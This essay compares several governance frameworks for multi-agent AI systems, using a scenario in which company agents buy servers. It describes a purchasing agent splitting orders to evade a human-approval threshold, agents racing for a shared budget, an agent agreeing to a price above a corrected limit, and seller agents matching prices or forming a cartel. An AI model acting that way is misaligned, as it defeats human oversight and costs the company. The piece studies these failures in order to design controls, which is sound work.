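Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Suppose a company has three agents buy computer equipment from suppliers' agents in an online marketplace, and any order above $10,000 needs human approval.

One of the agents needs ten servers at $4,000 each. It places five orders of two servers each, at $8,000 an order, and so spends $40,000 without approval. Reid and colleagues describe a similar invented scenario, in which an agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999 and the company loses its bulk discounts.

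The frameworks would restrict the agents in different ways. The last three don't cover company purchasing, so their rows are inferred from their general principles.

| Framework | Limits on the agents | What humans decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Spending limits and approval gates, with no attempt to perfect the agents' reasoning | Large purchases |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Order forms, shared definitions, a permission check before each deal and a delay after it | Purchases with serious consequences; terms of the marketplace |
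| Dochkina | A fixed mission and approved standards; agents choose their own procedures | The mission, and any change to the standards |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A separate market with approved connections to the outside | Whether each payment may leave the market |
| *pAI-Econ-claude* | A fixed sequence of steps, with critics that can object | How to answer objections; choices that are expensive to undo |

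They disagree most clearly about how many purchases a person should check. If the agents place 300 orders a day and each check takes five minutes, checking every order takes 25 hours of work a day. Checking only orders over $10,000 takes 75 minutes if they make up 5% of the total, but the agents can then avoid checks by splitting orders. A weekly cap on total spending with each supplier would catch the five server orders. The Australian framework suggests such cumulative caps for agents in open environments, and they would be just as useful here.

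The three agents may also share a budget. Ghoroghi warns that checking requests one at a time encourages agents to use up a shared allowance before the others can. Giving each agent its own budget would prevent this, though one agent might then run short while another had money left over.

The next disagreement is over who may raise the $10,000 limit. Under Dochkina's proposal, the agents could raise it if it counts as a procedure, but could only suggest raising it if it counts as a standard. Ghoroghi's criterion would probably require a human to raise it, because the company's owners would bear the loss if the agents raised it too far, whereas waiting for a human would usually only delay some orders.

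Limits can also change during a negotiation. In one of the Australian framework's examples, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A second check just before the deal would have prevented this. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel after the deal, but the supplier would have to hold the goods while the company could keep looking for a better price. Suppliers might charge more to compensate.

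Separation has a limit here because the company can't buy real servers from inside a sealed sandbox. It could still use a sandbox to rehearse with simulated suppliers. The Australian framework recommends joint tests with the suppliers' real agents over simulations, since simulated suppliers reflect the company's guesses about how real ones behave.

The frameworks also imply different rules for messages. Under the rules of *pAI-Econ-claude*, the three purchasing agents could share files of requirements and quotes without messaging each other. But bargaining with suppliers requires exchanging offers. A form with fields for price, quantity and delivery date would allow that while giving suppliers' agents less room to arrange a cartel than free text would. The form wouldn't stop them from matching each other's public prices, as the sellers in Anthropic's experiment did.
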